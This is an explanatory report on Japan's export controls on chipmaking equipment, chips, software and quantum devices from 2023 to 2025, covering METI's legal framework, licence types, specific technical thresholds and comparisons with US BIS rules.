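# Japan's semiconductor export controls and End User List since 2023

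## How does Japan control exports of chip technology?

Japan requires exporters to obtain licences for certain chipmaking equipment, chips, and related software and technology. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) writes the rules and grants the licences under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act (FEFTA) of 1949. Japan has licensed exports for decades, but METI first applied the rules to a wide range of advanced chipmaking tools in July 2023, when it added 23 kinds of equipment. It has since added more tools, chips, software and quantum devices, tightened the rules for goods not on its control list, and placed more Chinese organisations on its End User List, a reference list of foreign organisations that may be involved in weapons development.

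The chips that train and run AI systems come from a few very advanced factories. A country that cannot buy these chips must equip such a factory with chipmaking tools to make its own. Chips are built layer by layer on a silicon wafer. Machines deposit a thin film, print a circuit pattern on it with light (lithography), etch away the material the pattern leaves exposed, and clean the wafer. Other machines heat the wafer to improve the film (annealing) or inspect the masks that carry the pattern.

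Japanese firms sell tools for all of these steps. In *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, the lawyers Nakagawa, Matsumto and Zhang (2023) judged that the items METI chose in 2023 were mainly ones in which Japanese industry has an advantage. Nishimura Yasutoshi, then METI minister, also stressed the industry's competitive strength when he announced the plan, according to *半導体製造装置 23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023), a summary by CISTEC, the Japanese centre that advises exporters on security controls. China was Japanese toolmakers' largest overseas market in fiscal 2021, with 33 percent of their overseas sales, according to a reporter quoted in METI's *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2023).

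### The layers of law

FEFTA began as a law for rationing foreign exchange after the war, and export control is still a small part of it. *Overview of Japan's Export Controls* (Aoi, 2015) dates the modern control system to 1987, when it emerged that Japan had sent advanced machine tools to the Soviet Union in breach of the Western embargo. After an uproar in Washington, the Japanese government raised the penalties and ordered companies to set up compliance programmes. Article 1 of the Act nevertheless commits the state to the "minimum necessary control" of foreign trade. Article 48 requires a licence to export specified goods and Article 25 requires one to transfer specified technology, but neither article names any products.

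Two cabinet orders list the controlled products. The Export Trade Control Order covers goods, and the Foreign Exchange Order covers technologies. Both divide their lists into numbered items, and chip goods fall under Item 7, electronics. METI's *Security Export Control Guidance [Introduction]* (2025) lists integrated circuits as the first sub-item and chipmaking equipment as number 16, followed by masks, wafers and the light-sensitive coatings called resists. Computers fall under Item 8.

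These entries run to only a few words each. The thresholds that decide whether a machine needs a licence are in a 1991 ministerial ordinance, which METI can amend alone. METI also issues notices, which rank below the ordinance and define its terms. In May 2023, for example, METI's *「輸出貿易管理令の運用について」等の一部改正について* (2023) defined "dry etching" to include etching by radicals or ions, whether or not the reactions run in sequence. A maker of tools that etch one atomic layer at a time, in alternating steps, therefore cannot easily argue that its product falls outside the definition. Aoi called the whole structure "a tangled web", and the yearly compilation that exporters keep at hand ran to 1,000 pages.

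The layering made it easier for METI to add the 23 tools. Sub-item 16 already covered equipment for making or testing semiconductor devices in general, so METI only had to rewrite the ordinance, not the Act or the cabinet order. Nakagawa and colleagues count 33 controlled categories of chipmaking equipment after the change, up from ten. METI published its draft on 31 March 2023, took comments until 29 April, issued the final text on 23 May, and brought it into force on 23 July.

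If the cabinet orders also have to change, the Cabinet must act, but the Diet, Japan's parliament, still does not have to. The amendment described in METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正（重要・新興品目等）* (2025) went through this longer process. The government published the cabinet order on 28 March 2025, METI followed with the ordinance and notices on 3 April, and all of them took effect on 28 May.

METI uses the same process for routine updates. International regimes agree on lists of sensitive goods, and METI writes the agreed changes into Japanese law, as in its December 2023 update, *国際輸出管理レジーム会合の合意事項等に係る省令改正等の概要について*. The relevant regime for chips is the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members decide by consensus which arms and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to control. In 2015, Aoi could still describe Japan's lists as "basically identical" to those of the regimes and the Chemical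 Weapons Convention.

The 23 tools broke with that pattern because Japan used a routine legal procedure to control items that Wassenaar had not agreed to control. METI's summary of the change, *「輸出貿易管理令別表第一及び外国為替令別表の規定に基づき貨物又は技術を定める省令の一部を改正する省令」等の改正の概要について* (2023), presented them as a supplement to Wassenaar and cited other countries' recent controls on chipmaking equipment among the reasons. Nishimura said that Japan would also work to have the items adopted in Wassenaar itself.

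### List control and catch-all control

Under list control, goods that meet a published specification need an export licence for every destination, whether the buyer is in Texas or Shanghai. Japan's *Cabinet Order on Export Trade Control* (1949) exempts small consignments of goods in Item 7 and several other items, up to a total value of one million yen, or 50,000 yen for certain goods. The exemption does not apply to some destinations, or where there are signs that the goods will be used in weapons. It can matter for chips and spare parts, but hardly for a whole machine. A licence normally lasts six months, and customs officers check that the exporter holds one.

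The same system covers technology. Sharing a drawing, program or email, or giving a training course, can require a licence, even inside Japan if the recipient counts as a non-resident. Since May 2022, the rule has also covered disclosures to residents under strong foreign influence, such as people who get at least a quarter of their income from a foreign government. For the 23 tools, METI added controls on programs designed for using them. Technology for designing or making the tools came under control automatically because the ordinance already covered such technology for any listed equipment.

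Catch-all control covers unlisted items, apart from goods such as food and timber. An unlisted item needs a licence if it is likely to be used to develop, make or use weapons. The requirement arises if METI sends the exporter an inform notice, which makes a particular transaction subject to licence, or if the exporter's own checks on the end use and end user raise concern. Exporters use the End User List in these checks.

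At the end of 2023, an exporter selling to China had to check for links to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and missiles. If the link was to conventional weapons, it needed a licence only if METI sent a notice, a gap that a reform in October 2025 narrowed. Both rules exempted exports to Group A, 27 countries with strict export controls of their own, including the United States, South Korea and the Netherlands.

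Catch-all control is therefore a weak way to restrict chipmaking. Its conditions all concern weapons, so a Chinese factory's production of advanced chips does not trigger it by itself. If METI wants to review sales of a tool to civilian chipmakers, it has to add the tool to the list of controlled goods.

### Bulk and individual licences

List control requires a licence for every destination, but METI makes licences easier to get for some destinations than for others. By default, exporters must apply for an individual licence for each shipment. Companies with sound internal controls can instead hold a bulk licence, which covers many shipments over a period. A general bulk licence covers less sensitive combinations of goods and trusted destinations. A special general bulk licence covers more destinations but requires a compliance programme. A specific bulk licence covers only repeated sales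 to a single customer with whom the exporter already has a continuing business relationship.

METI sorts countries into groups and decides which of these licences an exporter may use for each group. Nakagawa and colleagues describe the arrangement for the 23 tools as follows.

| What is exported | United States and other trusted partners (i-1) | Middle group (to-2) | China and others (to-3) | North Korea and others (chi) |
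|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tools | General or special general | Special general | Specific only | No bulk licence |
| Technology for using them | General or special general | Special general | Specific only | No bulk licence |
| Technology for designing or making them | Specific only | Specific only | Specific only | No bulk licence |

*通達改正（令和４年）* (2022), a set of METI slides from October of that year, shows the ministry creating the third group for one kind of lithography equipment and excluding that group from the special general licence. Less than a year later, in 2023, METI applied the same distinction to a much longer list of machines. The last row of the table, which covers the knowledge needed to build the tools, is stricter than the rest. Even an American recipient gets no easier type of bulk licence than a Chinese one.

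Nishimura said more bluntly that about 160 countries, including China, would fall outside bulk licensing and need individual licences. CISTEC counted 42 favoured places, made up of the Wassenaar Arrangement members other than Russia and Japan, plus Taiwan and Singapore. Nishimura's account omits the specific bulk licence, which the lawyers' table and METI's 2022 slides both show as open to the third group. That licence could matter a good deal to an established Chinese customer, if METI agrees to grant it, but it makes little difference to a new one, which has no continuing relationship to rely on.

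The minister also insisted that the measure was not an embargo. METI would look for a risk of military use and could approve a sale where it found none. How strict the control is in practice therefore depends on how METI handles applications, which an exporter cannot tell from the published specifications. CSIS, a Washington think tank, points out in *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* that the controls apply regardless of destination, although press reports described China as the target. This is correct for the list of controlled equipment, but the table of bulk licences treats China differently from Japan's allies.

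### The 23 items of 2023

METI grouped the 23 items by production step, with eleven for deposition, four for lithography, three for etching, three for cleaning, one for annealing and one for inspection. Five of them serve extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest patterns. These are tools for coating and developing wafers, for making and inspecting masks, and for producing pellicles, the thin covers that protect a mask, as well as the pellicles themselves. Another item covers lithography machines of the generation before EUV. The ordinance defines them as machines that use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres or more and for which the wavelength times 0.25, divided by the numerical aperture of the lens, is 45 or less. At 193 nanometres, this requires an aperture of at least about 1.07. A lens working in air cannot exceed 1, so the formula covers machines that put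 water between the lens and the wafer but not older dry ones. Among the other thresholds, one covers wet etching that removes silicon germanium at least 100 times faster than silicon, which is useful in making gate-all-around transistors, the most advanced design for logic chips. Another covers the etching of holes less than 100 nanometres wide and more than 30 times as deep as they are wide.

### The American rules before and after

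The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, had acted nine months earlier. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, issued in October 2022, restricted advanced computing chips, computers containing them and certain chipmaking items. It also controlled goods intended for use in supercomputers or chip production. US persons had to obtain permission before supporting advanced chip production in China, according to METI's *Trends in export and investment control policies by major countries*. BIS (2023) said the rule was meant to restrict China's military modernisation and degrade its ability to violate human rights.

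Washington then asked Japan and the Netherlands, the other two homes of major toolmakers, to take similar steps, according to Jiji Press' *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023). Nishimura denied that Japan was following the American rule and said Japan itself considered the measure necessary. The 2023 list gives him some support, since its coverage of deposition tools was wider than that of 3B090, the American control entry for those tools at the time. CISTEC compared the two and found that one of Japan's eleven deposition items covered at least 95 percent of 3B090, while the other ten had no counterpart in it. But the timing and the American request make it hard to treat the decision as wholly independent, and METI's own summary had cited other countries' controls.

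BIS revised its rules in October 2023. METI says the changes were meant to block chips that suppliers had designed to get around the 2022 limits and to stop deliveries to China through third countries. BIS widened the range of controlled chips and equipment and extended the controls to destinations beyond China and Macau. At the end of 2023, the United States controlled advanced chips, chipmaking tools and certain end uses, while Japan's new measure covered chipmaking tools and related technology.

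Three further American instruments have no direct equivalent in the Japanese system of 2023. The Entity List names organisations that need a licence to receive specified items subject to US rules, often with a presumption that BIS will refuse it. BIS added the Chinese chipmakers SMIC in December 2020 and YMTC in December 2022. The foreign direct product rule extends US licensing to goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. BIS applied it to the telecoms firm Huawei in May 2020, and in October 2022 it widened the range of foreign-made items that need a licence for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. The de minimis rule brings a foreign-made product under US rules if controlled American parts, software or technology exceed a set share of its value, usually 25 percent. A Japanese machine bound for China can therefore need licences from both BIS and METI.

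## What did Japan add to its control list in 2024?

METI changed the control list twice in 2024. On 1 February it revised 15 entries, mostly for nuclear and biological items, lasers and engines, to follow decisions of the international regimes. On 8 September it added four items that the Wassenaar Arrangement had not agreed to control: microscopes for imaging chips, technology for gate-all-around transistors, chips that work at extremely low temperatures, and quantum computers. METI's *Update on Japan's Export Controls*, a presentation from October 2024, lists these as four items, but the ordinance also has a separate entry for software that turns microscope images into chip design files, which METI counts together with the microscopes.

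### From the proposal to the ordinance

On 24 April 2024 an advisory panel to METI published an interim report on export controls. The Wassenaar Arrangement works by consensus, so one government can block a new control for political reasons. The panel recommended that Japan and like-minded members start controlling an item without waiting for consensus if the technical discussion had matured and many countries agreed on the need. It also wanted these countries to act at about the same time, so that companies would compete on equal terms.

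METI opened its draft to public comment two days later. It said that the additions drew on discussions in the regimes and that several countries had already taken similar measures. CISTEC thought this was probably the first joint response by like-minded countries to the deadlock in Wassenaar, which it attributed partly to refusals by Russia, a member.

METI issued the final ordinance on 8 July, and it took effect on 8 September, according to METI's overview of the ordinance and the commencement clause of METI's accompanying notice. The law firm Baker McKenzie gives 8 September in the Japanese text of its own notice but 9 September in the English text. 8 September was a Sunday, so the English text may be giving the first working day under the new rules.

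Some later accounts also confuse these items with the ones METI added on 28 May 2025. TIMEWELL, a Japanese company, corrected a column that had placed quantum computers and gate-all-around technology in the 2025 package, when both had come under control in 2024.

### Microscopes and software for copying chips

A competitor can copy a chip by removing its layers one at a time and photographing each with a scanning electron microscope. Software then aligns the pictures and reconstructs the circuit. METI gave only one general reason for all its additions, which was to keep the technology from military use. BIS's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024), the American rule covering the same items, gives a reason for each. BIS controlled the microscopes to protect chip innovation in the United States and other supplier countries from reverse engineering.

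According to METI's slides on the ordinance, a microscope designed for imaging chips needs a licence if it meets all of these conditions:

- its stage, which moves the sample, can be positioned to within less than 30 nanometres;
- it can measure the position of the stage with a laser interferometer;
- it can calibrate positions within the field of view against a laser measurement of length;
- it can collect and store images of more than 200 million pixels;
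- neighbouring fields of view overlap by less than 5 percent in each direction;
- the overlap where it joins images is less than 50 nanometres;
- its accelerating voltage is above 21 kilovolts.

Together these conditions describe a microscope that can photograph a whole chip as a mosaic of very precisely placed images. METI exempted microscopes whose loading port takes the standard carriers that move wafers around a factory, so the entry excludes most of the microscopes that chipmakers use to inspect wafers on production lines.

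The software entry has no numerical threshold. It covers programs designed to extract layout data from the microscope's images, align the layers, and generate either a multilayer design file or a netlist, which records how the circuit's parts connect. The layout data are in GDSII, an industry-standard file format for chip layouts, or an equivalent format. The BIS entry lists the same functions in almost the same words.

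### Technology for gate-all-around transistors

A transistor's gate switches the current in its channel on and off. In a gate-all-around transistor (GAAFET), the gate surrounds the channel, which gives it tighter control of the current. BIS explained its controls on the technology by writing that chips made this way are more capable, use less power, should tolerate radiation better, and enable faster AI and other military and commercial applications.

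Japan's new entry covers the knowledge needed to design or make such chips, but not the finished chips. This includes "process recipes", the conditions and settings for a particular production step. METI exempted information for qualifying or maintaining tools. It also exempted process design kits, the files that help chip designers fit their work to a factory's process, unless the kits contain libraries for chips already on the control list.

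Exporters were unsure how much technology the control covered. In CISTEC's *2024年度 貨物等省令等に係る改正（R6.7.8公布）説明会（FAQ）* (2024), a set of questions and answers from a briefing on the ordinance, one company asked whether all technology for a chip generation would need a licence once most advanced chips use gate-all-around transistors, even technology with no direct bearing on the transistor. The answer only restated that "required" technology is what an exporter needs to reach or exceed the controlled performance, characteristics or functions, and told companies to judge each case. Another exporter asked about resist materials for other parts of a gate-all-around chip and received much the same answer.

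The BIS entry has the same core wording and the same exemption for tool maintenance, but it excludes chip layout files, the software used to produce them, and the vertical gate-all-around structures in 3D NAND, a type of flash memory. METI's ordinance and notice do not contain these exclusions, so the Japanese control is broader as written.

### Cryogenic CMOS circuits

CMOS is the standard kind of circuit in digital electronics. Ordinary CMOS chips work down to about −40 °C, but quantum processors that use superconducting circuits typically need temperatures within 0.02 degrees of absolute zero. Engineers therefore keep the control electronics at a distance and run cables to the processor. BIS explained that the cabling delays the signals and makes it hard to add more quantum bits (qubits), the basic units of a quantum computer. A CMOS chip that works in extreme cold can sit inside the refrigerator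 with the processor.

Japan requires a licence to export CMOS circuits designed to operate at or below −268.65 °C, or 4.5 degrees above absolute zero. BIS set the same temperature limit. Neither government set a minimum speed or computing power, so the controls cover even simple circuits designed for that temperature. METI left out chips that an older entry already covers. Exporters of custom chips must check both the new entry and the entry for the device that will use the chip.

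### Quantum computers

A sufficiently large and accurate quantum computer could break some widely used encryption, which makes the technology valuable to intelligence services. Machines in 2024 were far too small and error-prone to do this, so METI and BIS set thresholds to cover machines on the way to that scale.

The thresholds combine the number of qubits with the average error rate of the controlled-NOT gate, an operation in which the state of one qubit determines whether another flips. The qubit count includes physical qubits, before any error correction, and only those that the machine can control, connect and use for computation. Japan and the United States adopted the same eight bands.

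| Usable physical qubits | Licence needed if the error rate is |
|---|---|
| 34 to 99 | 0.01 percent or less |
| 100 to 199 | 0.1 percent or less |
| 200 to 349 | 0.2 percent or less |
| 350 to 499 | 0.3 percent or less |
| 500 to 699 | 0.4 percent or less |
| 700 to 1,099 | 0.5 percent or less |
| 1,100 to 1,999 | 0.6 percent or less |
| 2,000 or more | any |

The maximum error rate for a controlled machine rises with size because larger machines can tolerate more errors and still correct or reduce them. BIS also wanted to control small machines with very good qubits, since these may be easier to scale up than larger machines with poor ones. Because the limits are set in bands, a 99-qubit machine with an error rate of 0.05 percent needs no licence, but a 100-qubit machine with the same error rate does.

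Both governments exempted quantum annealers, which solve a narrower range of problems by a different method. Both also restrict exports of qubit chips and the control and measurement parts specially designed for a listed computer. CISTEC's Q&A confirms that this entry excludes ordinary lenses and optical fibres unless they meet the definition of such parts. The related technology entry covers knowledge for designing and making the parts, but not the complete computer.

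### Licences by destination

Data Center Dynamics correctly reported that the draft would not exempt even favoured trading partners such as South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan. However, the practical burden also depends on which bulk licences METI offers.

For the microscopes and cryogenic circuits, METI offers the same bulk licences as for the 23 tools of 2023. Its rules for quantum computers are stricter, and both the middle group of countries and China can get only the specific bulk licence for repeated sales to one customer.

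As with the 23 tools, the rules are stricter for technology and software than for goods. For gate-all-around technology, the image-processing software, and the design and production technology for the other new items, the only bulk licence METI offers is the specific one, even for transfers to trusted partners. METI's head office handles applications for individual licences to transfer this technology or software to trusted partners, while regional offices handle those for goods.

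### The American rule and its licence exception

BIS published its rule on 6 September 2024 with immediate effect, except that exporters had until 5 November to comply for quantum items going to a group of mostly allied countries. The rule created 18 new entries on the American control list and revised nine others. Like Japan's list control, it requires a licence for every destination. BIS presumes approval for the allied group and refusal for China and other countries that are of national security concern or under a US arms embargo. METI's notice contains no such presumption, so a company applying to METI to export to China has less indication of whether it will get a licence.

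BIS was more lenient about foreign staff. US law can treat sharing technology with a foreign employee as an export. BIS issued general licences that let companies share quantum technology with staff from China and similar countries, and gate-all-around technology with such staff if they were already employed. Companies using these licences had to file annual reports. BIS argued that American quantum companies depend on foreign experts. More than half of US universities' quantum-related degrees go to temporary residents.

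The rule also created a licence exception, Implemented Export Controls, which lets exporters ship an item without a licence to countries that have equivalent controls on it. BIS keeps a table of eligible countries for each item, so shipments of quantum computers to a country may be exempt while shipments of cryogenic coolers still need a licence. The exception rewards governments that adopt matching controls, and the table is a useful measure of how closely their controls match.

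The 5 September version of BIS's table, *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024), listed Japan as eligible only for two types of dry etching equipment and related software. Japan's new ordinance took effect on 8 September, and BIS updated the table on 17 September. An October rule, *Updated License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024), explains that BIS changed Japan's entries to match Japan's implementation. The table below compares the two countries' controls and shows Japan's position in BIS's 2 December 2024 version.

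| Item in the BIS rule | Japanese control | Japan eligible from |
|---|---|---|
| Two types of dry etching equipment | In force since July 2023 | 6 September 2024 |
| Microscopes for imaging chips | Same purpose; accepted by BIS as equivalent | 17 September 2024 |
| Software for multilayer design files | Same functions | 17 September 2024 |
| Gate-all-around technology | Same core wording, without two of the US limits | 17 September 2024 |
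| Cryogenic CMOS circuits | Same temperature | 17 September 2024 |
| Quantum computers and their parts | Same eight bands | 17 September 2024 |
| Masks for EUV lithography | Not in the 2024 package | Not eligible |
| Cryogenic coolers, amplifiers and wafer probers | Not in the 2024 package | Not eligible |
| Silicon and germanium enriched for qubits | Not in the 2024 package | Not eligible |
| Metal 3D printers and coating technology for heat-resistant composites | Not in the 2024 package | Not eligible |

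Japan matched the items closest to advanced chips and complete quantum computers, but left out much of the equipment and material for building quantum computers.

### Controls in other allied countries

Several allies qualified for more items than Japan. Italy and the United Kingdom qualified for every item on the first day, and Finland, Norway and the Netherlands had joined them by 2 December. Australia, Canada, France, Germany and Spain qualified from the start for quantum computers and gate-all-around technology, but not for the whole list. South Korea and Taiwan, home to the chipmakers Samsung and TSMC, were not in the December table.

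Each government put the shared items into its own law. The British order, *Amendments to the Export Control Order 2008*, created entry PL9013, which restricts exports to any destination and begins with cryogenic CMOS circuits. BIS gave such items their own number range on its control list to separate them from items agreed in the regimes, and committed to seeking their adoption in the relevant regime. Until that happens, exporters have to check each country's list because there is no common binding text.

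### Did Japan follow Washington?

METI published its draft controls on the new items more than four months before the BIS rule and its final ordinance two months before, so the dates do not support the view that Japan copied the United States. The American rule took effect only two days before Japan's. BIS wrote that its controls were consistent with those that several partners had already implemented.

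Wassenaar members most likely worked out the text of these controls together, then adopted it nationally when consensus failed. The eight quantum bands are too specific for two governments to have arrived at them separately, and BIS described its rule as the product of extensive discussions with partners. One of the exporters' questions in CISTEC's collection also quotes an English "original" of the definition of cryogenic CMOS, numbered 3.A.1.a.15 in the style of the Wassenaar lists. The United States probably had a large part in that work, but Japan's ordinance was not a response to a finished US rule.

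The timing of the controls on etching equipment is some evidence of influence in the other direction. Japan had required licences to export its listed etching tools to any destination since 2023, while BIS extended its own control on the two types of dry etching equipment to all destinations only in September 2024.

The same Japanese ordinance revised the thresholds for seven of the 23 tools, and here METI did follow the United States. METI said it had considered other countries' latest controls and wanted to ensure a level playing field. CISTEC compared the texts and found that the revisions closed the gaps with the existing American thresholds.

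METI widened Japan's control on deposition tools in several ways. It added tools that deposit cobalt by electroless plating, as well as certain vertical furnaces. It lowered a temperature threshold from 45 to 30 °C for one type of tool that builds up metal films one atomic layer at a time. For tools that fill the gaps between metal wires with insulation, the old rule applied only to gaps more than 50 nanometres deep. The new rule covers any gap that is less than 25 nanometres wide and at least as deep as it is wide.

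Japan relaxed its control on lithography machines when it matched the American threshold. Under the 2023 rule, a machine needed a licence if its wavelength and lens met the formula for immersion lithography. Since September 2024, it needs one only if it can also align a new pattern with an existing one to within 2.4 nanometres, so this entry no longer covers less accurate immersion machines.

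## Which chipmaking tools did Japan add in 2025, and do they match the US list?

On 28 May 2025 Japan began to require licences for ten more groups of chipmaking tools, for EUV lithography masks and for three kinds of chip design software. Nearly all of them match items in BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which took effect on 2 December 2024. That US rule added 21 kinds of equipment and four kinds of software. Japan adopted 19 of the 21 and three of the four, one of them in a narrower form. The same Japanese amendment covered advanced chips and cryogenic cooling equipment.

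### From the draft to the ordinance

METI took public comments on its draft from 31 January to 1 March 2025. *Japan tightens export controls on semiconductors and quantum tech* (Chiang and Wang) reported criticism from China. The Cabinet approved the necessary cabinet order on 25 March, and the government published it on 28 March. METI published the ordinance with the detailed specifications on 3 April.

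The new chipmaking tools appear only in the ordinance because the cabinet order already had headings for chipmaking equipment and masks. METI's announcement of the Cabinet decision lists the items that needed new headings, including metal 3D printers, cryogenic coolers and some silicon and germanium compounds. The law firm Baker McKenzie listed only the cabinet order's items in its summary of the amendment, so a toolmaker who relied on that summary could have missed the new tools.

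In its notice, METI moved certain goods and technologies from the general or special general bulk licence to the stricter specific bulk licence, but it let exporters of these items continue under the old rules until 28 November 2025.

METI explained its 2023 and 2024 amendments by citing other countries' latest controls on chipmaking equipment. In its overview of the 2025 amendment, it mentioned only international coordination and Japan's role as a responsible holder of technology. It added that some, but not all, of the revisions reflect agreements in the Wassenaar Arrangement.

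Only a small share of the changes to controls on chipmaking tools appears to come from Wassenaar. BIS attributed just one of its matching tool changes to a Wassenaar agreement, and it covers reactors that grow crystals of compound semiconductors from metal-organic gases. Both governments added oxygen to the list of elements that make such a reactor subject to control, in response to faster growth of gallium oxide.

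### The press figure of 21 items

Many accounts of the amendment say Japan added "21 items". In *Japan's 2025 Advanced Semiconductor Export Control Amendment and All-Destination Licensing*, Hamamoto (2026) traced the number to press reports on the January draft but could not match it to the final ordinance. METI's slides on the final text describe each change but give no total.

At least two ways of counting produce 21. One takes METI's ten headings for new chipmaking tools and adds the EUV masks, the three kinds of software, advanced chips, computers containing them, cryogenic amplifiers, cryogenic coolers, enriched silicon and germanium, metal 3D printers and a coating technology. The other counts only tools, masks and software, but lists each tool under the ten headings separately, which gives 17 tools, one kind of mask and three kinds of software.

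The first count is the more likely origin of the "21 items" reported in the press, since that figure covered semiconductor and quantum items together, but METI's text confirms neither count. The December 2024 US rule also happens to cover 21 tools, including two that Japan did not adopt. The press figure is therefore a poor guide to how many chipmaking tools Japan added.

### Plasma doping

Chipmakers add small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to silicon to change how it conducts electricity. In advanced transistors the silicon stands up from the wafer as fins or stacked sheets, and the dopants have to reach the sides as well as the top. BIS says plasma doping can place them in the sides.

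METI lists an ion implanter for plasma doping if it has at least one radio-frequency power source and at least one pulsed direct-current source, and can implant either n-type or p-type dopants. It exempts machines for wafers less than 300 millimetres in diameter.

### Immersion and imprint lithography

Japan already controlled immersion lithography machines that print fine patterns and align them accurately. The new entry covers equipment that can upgrade a lesser machine to that standard. An exporter needs a licence for equipment that works in or with a deep-ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machine if its maker designed or modified it to do all of the following:

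- bring the machine within the 2023 formula for immersion lithography (a result of 45 or less);
- improve the overlay accuracy, which is how precisely the machine places a new pattern on an existing one, to 2.4 nanometres or less;
- raise the number of wafers that a listed machine processes per hour by at least 1 percent, averaged over any period.

For the last condition, METI also counts a machine as listed if it reaches the controlled performance only with the new equipment.

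Imprint lithography presses a patterned template into a coating on the wafer, rather than projecting the pattern through a lens. METI lists any imprint machine with an overlay accuracy of 4.0 nanometres or better.

### Etching

Two of the new etching entries concern advanced packaging, in which manufacturers stack chips and connect them with through-silicon vias (TSVs), which are vertical connections through holes in the silicon. High-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside AI processors, depends on TSVs.

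One entry covers tools that etch the holes, or vias, if they remove more than 7 micrometres of silicon a minute, make holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide, and keep the variation in depth across the wafer to 2 percent or less. BIS believes that a depth-to-width ratio of ten separates the vias in advanced packages from those in older processes.

METI also defines the variation as the difference between the greatest and smallest depth, divided by their sum. If the holes on a wafer range from 97 to 100 micrometres deep, the variation is 3 divided by 197, or 1.5 percent, and the tool meets the condition. BIS set the same 2 percent limit but gave no formula, so a toolmaker that measures variation another way could reach different answers under the two rules.

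The other packaging entry covers tools that etch away the back of the wafer until the ends of the vias appear. A listed tool has at least two independent radio-frequency power sources, at least two independent gas supplies, a function that corrects for uneven wafer thickness, and a way to detect when it has exposed the vias.

A third entry covers etching for DRAM, the main working memory of computers. DRAM stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor, and as the memory cells shrink, the capacitors must become narrower. METI lists tools that etch insulating material to make holes with openings less than 40 nanometres wide and depths more than 30 times their width. Its 2023 list already covered tools that etch deep holes less than 100 nanometres wide. In the American version of that older entry, the tool must also have pulsed power and gas valves that switch in under 300 milliseconds.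 The new entry has no such hardware conditions, so a toolmaker cannot avoid it by using different parts to get the same result.

METI also widened an existing entry for directional dry etching. Previously, the entry covered a tool only if its gas valves switched in under 300 milliseconds and the plate holding the wafer had at least 20 zones with separate temperature control. The limits are now 500 milliseconds and ten zones.

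A separate entry covers EUV pattern-shaping tools, which trim or reshape a pattern after EUV lithography by hitting the wafer at an angle with ions, other particles or light. The entry has no numerical threshold.

### Deposition

METI added five kinds of deposition tool. For most of them, the thresholds describe the film or the feature that the tool can produce:

- **Tungsten contacts.** The tool deposits tungsten by physical vapour deposition, uses electromagnets to guide the ions, and is specially designed for features at least three times as deep as they are wide. BIS wrote that pure tungsten contacts help to overcome problems with electrical resistance in advanced chips.
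- **Molybdenum and ruthenium.** The tool deposits either metal, or both, one atomic layer at a time. Its source of metal vapour works above 75 °C, and its chamber uses a hydrogen-containing gas at a pressure of at least 4 kilopascals. The source may stand elsewhere in the factory, as some chipmakers keep toxic materials in a separate area.
- **Insulation between wires.** The tool deposits an insulating film and hardens it with ultraviolet light on the same platform, while keeping the wafer below 500 °C. The film has a dielectric constant below 3.0 and goes on metal features between 6 and 20 nanometres thick, with a pitch of less than 24 nanometres and an aspect ratio of at least 1.8.
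- **Carbon layers.** The tool deposits carbon with a density above 1.6 grams per cubic centimetre by chemical vapour deposition.
- **Insulators for DRAM.** The tool injects two or more liquid metal compounds and forms an even film in a single chamber. The film has a dielectric constant above 35 and covers features more than 50 times as deep as they are wide.

The new carbon entry partly offsets a relaxation elsewhere. The ordinance already covered tools that use plasma to deposit hard carbon films, which chipmakers use as masks for etching. That control used to apply to films more than 100 nanometres thick with a stress below 450 megapascals. It now applies to films more than 2 micrometres thick with a density above 1.7 grams per cubic centimetre. METI classed this change as a relaxation, but it released only tools for lighter films, because a tool for thinner films still needs a licence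 under the new carbon entry if their density exceeds 1.6 grams per cubic centimetre.

METI also removed a condition from several existing entries, which had covered some multi-chamber tools only if they kept the wafer in a near-vacuum or an inert gas between steps. BIS had removed the same condition in December, reasoning that pressure varies between systems and that the controls should depend on what a tool can do. Both governments also removed it for tools that grow crystalline silicon or silicon germanium. These tools now need a licence if they have a chamber for cleaning the wafer first and grow the crystal at 685 °C or less.

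### Annealing and cleaning

After doping, a chipmaker heats the wafer to make the dopants electrically active. Long heating also spreads the dopants too far, which matters more as transistors shrink. Some annealing tools therefore use lamps or lasers to heat the wafer very briefly. METI lists tools for 300-millimetre wafers that can heat them above 1,000 °C for less than 2 milliseconds. The time limit covers only the period above 1,000 °C.

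The new cleaning entry covers tools that clean one wafer at a time and dry it with supercritical carbon dioxide or by sublimation. When a liquid dries, its surface tension can pull the finest structures on a chip together and make them collapse. Supercritical carbon dioxide has no surface tension, and sublimation turns a solid straight into gas, so both methods avoid the problem.

### Inspection and measurement

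METI added one entry for tools that find defects on patterned wafers and another for tools that measure how well the layers line up.

The first covers tools for wafers of 300 millimetres or more that can detect defects of 21 nanometres or smaller. BIS considers this ability critical for making advanced chips. The tool must also have at least one of the following: a light source with a wavelength below 400 nanometres, an electron beam with a resolution of 1.65 nanometres or better, a cold field emission electron source, or two or more electron-beam sources. METI specifies that "light source" includes optical parts made from caesium lithium borate crystals, which convert laser light to other wavelengths. The American text does not mention these crystals.

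The second entry matters because of multi-patterning, in which a factory prints one dense layer in several passes. The technique lets a chipmaker use older lithography machines to make advanced chips, but only if each pass lines up closely with the others. METI lists two types of measuring tool:

- stand-alone tools that measure the shape of a wafer before exposure and use the result to improve the focus or alignment of an EUV machine, or of a DUV immersion machine with a numerical aperture above 1.3;
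- tools that measure focus or alignment on product wafers after the resist has been developed or the wafer etched, with an accuracy of 0.5 nanometres or better, and that either fit into the line that coats and develops the resist or can change wavelength and take a measurement in under 25 milliseconds.

A factory uses the first type to correct the exposure in advance, and the second to check the result and adjust the machine for later wafers.

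### EUV masks

An EUV mask is made from a blank whose many thin layers of molybdenum and silicon reflect light. METI now requires a licence for integrated-circuit EUV masks made from such a blank, with or without a protective pellicle, and for their parts and accessories.

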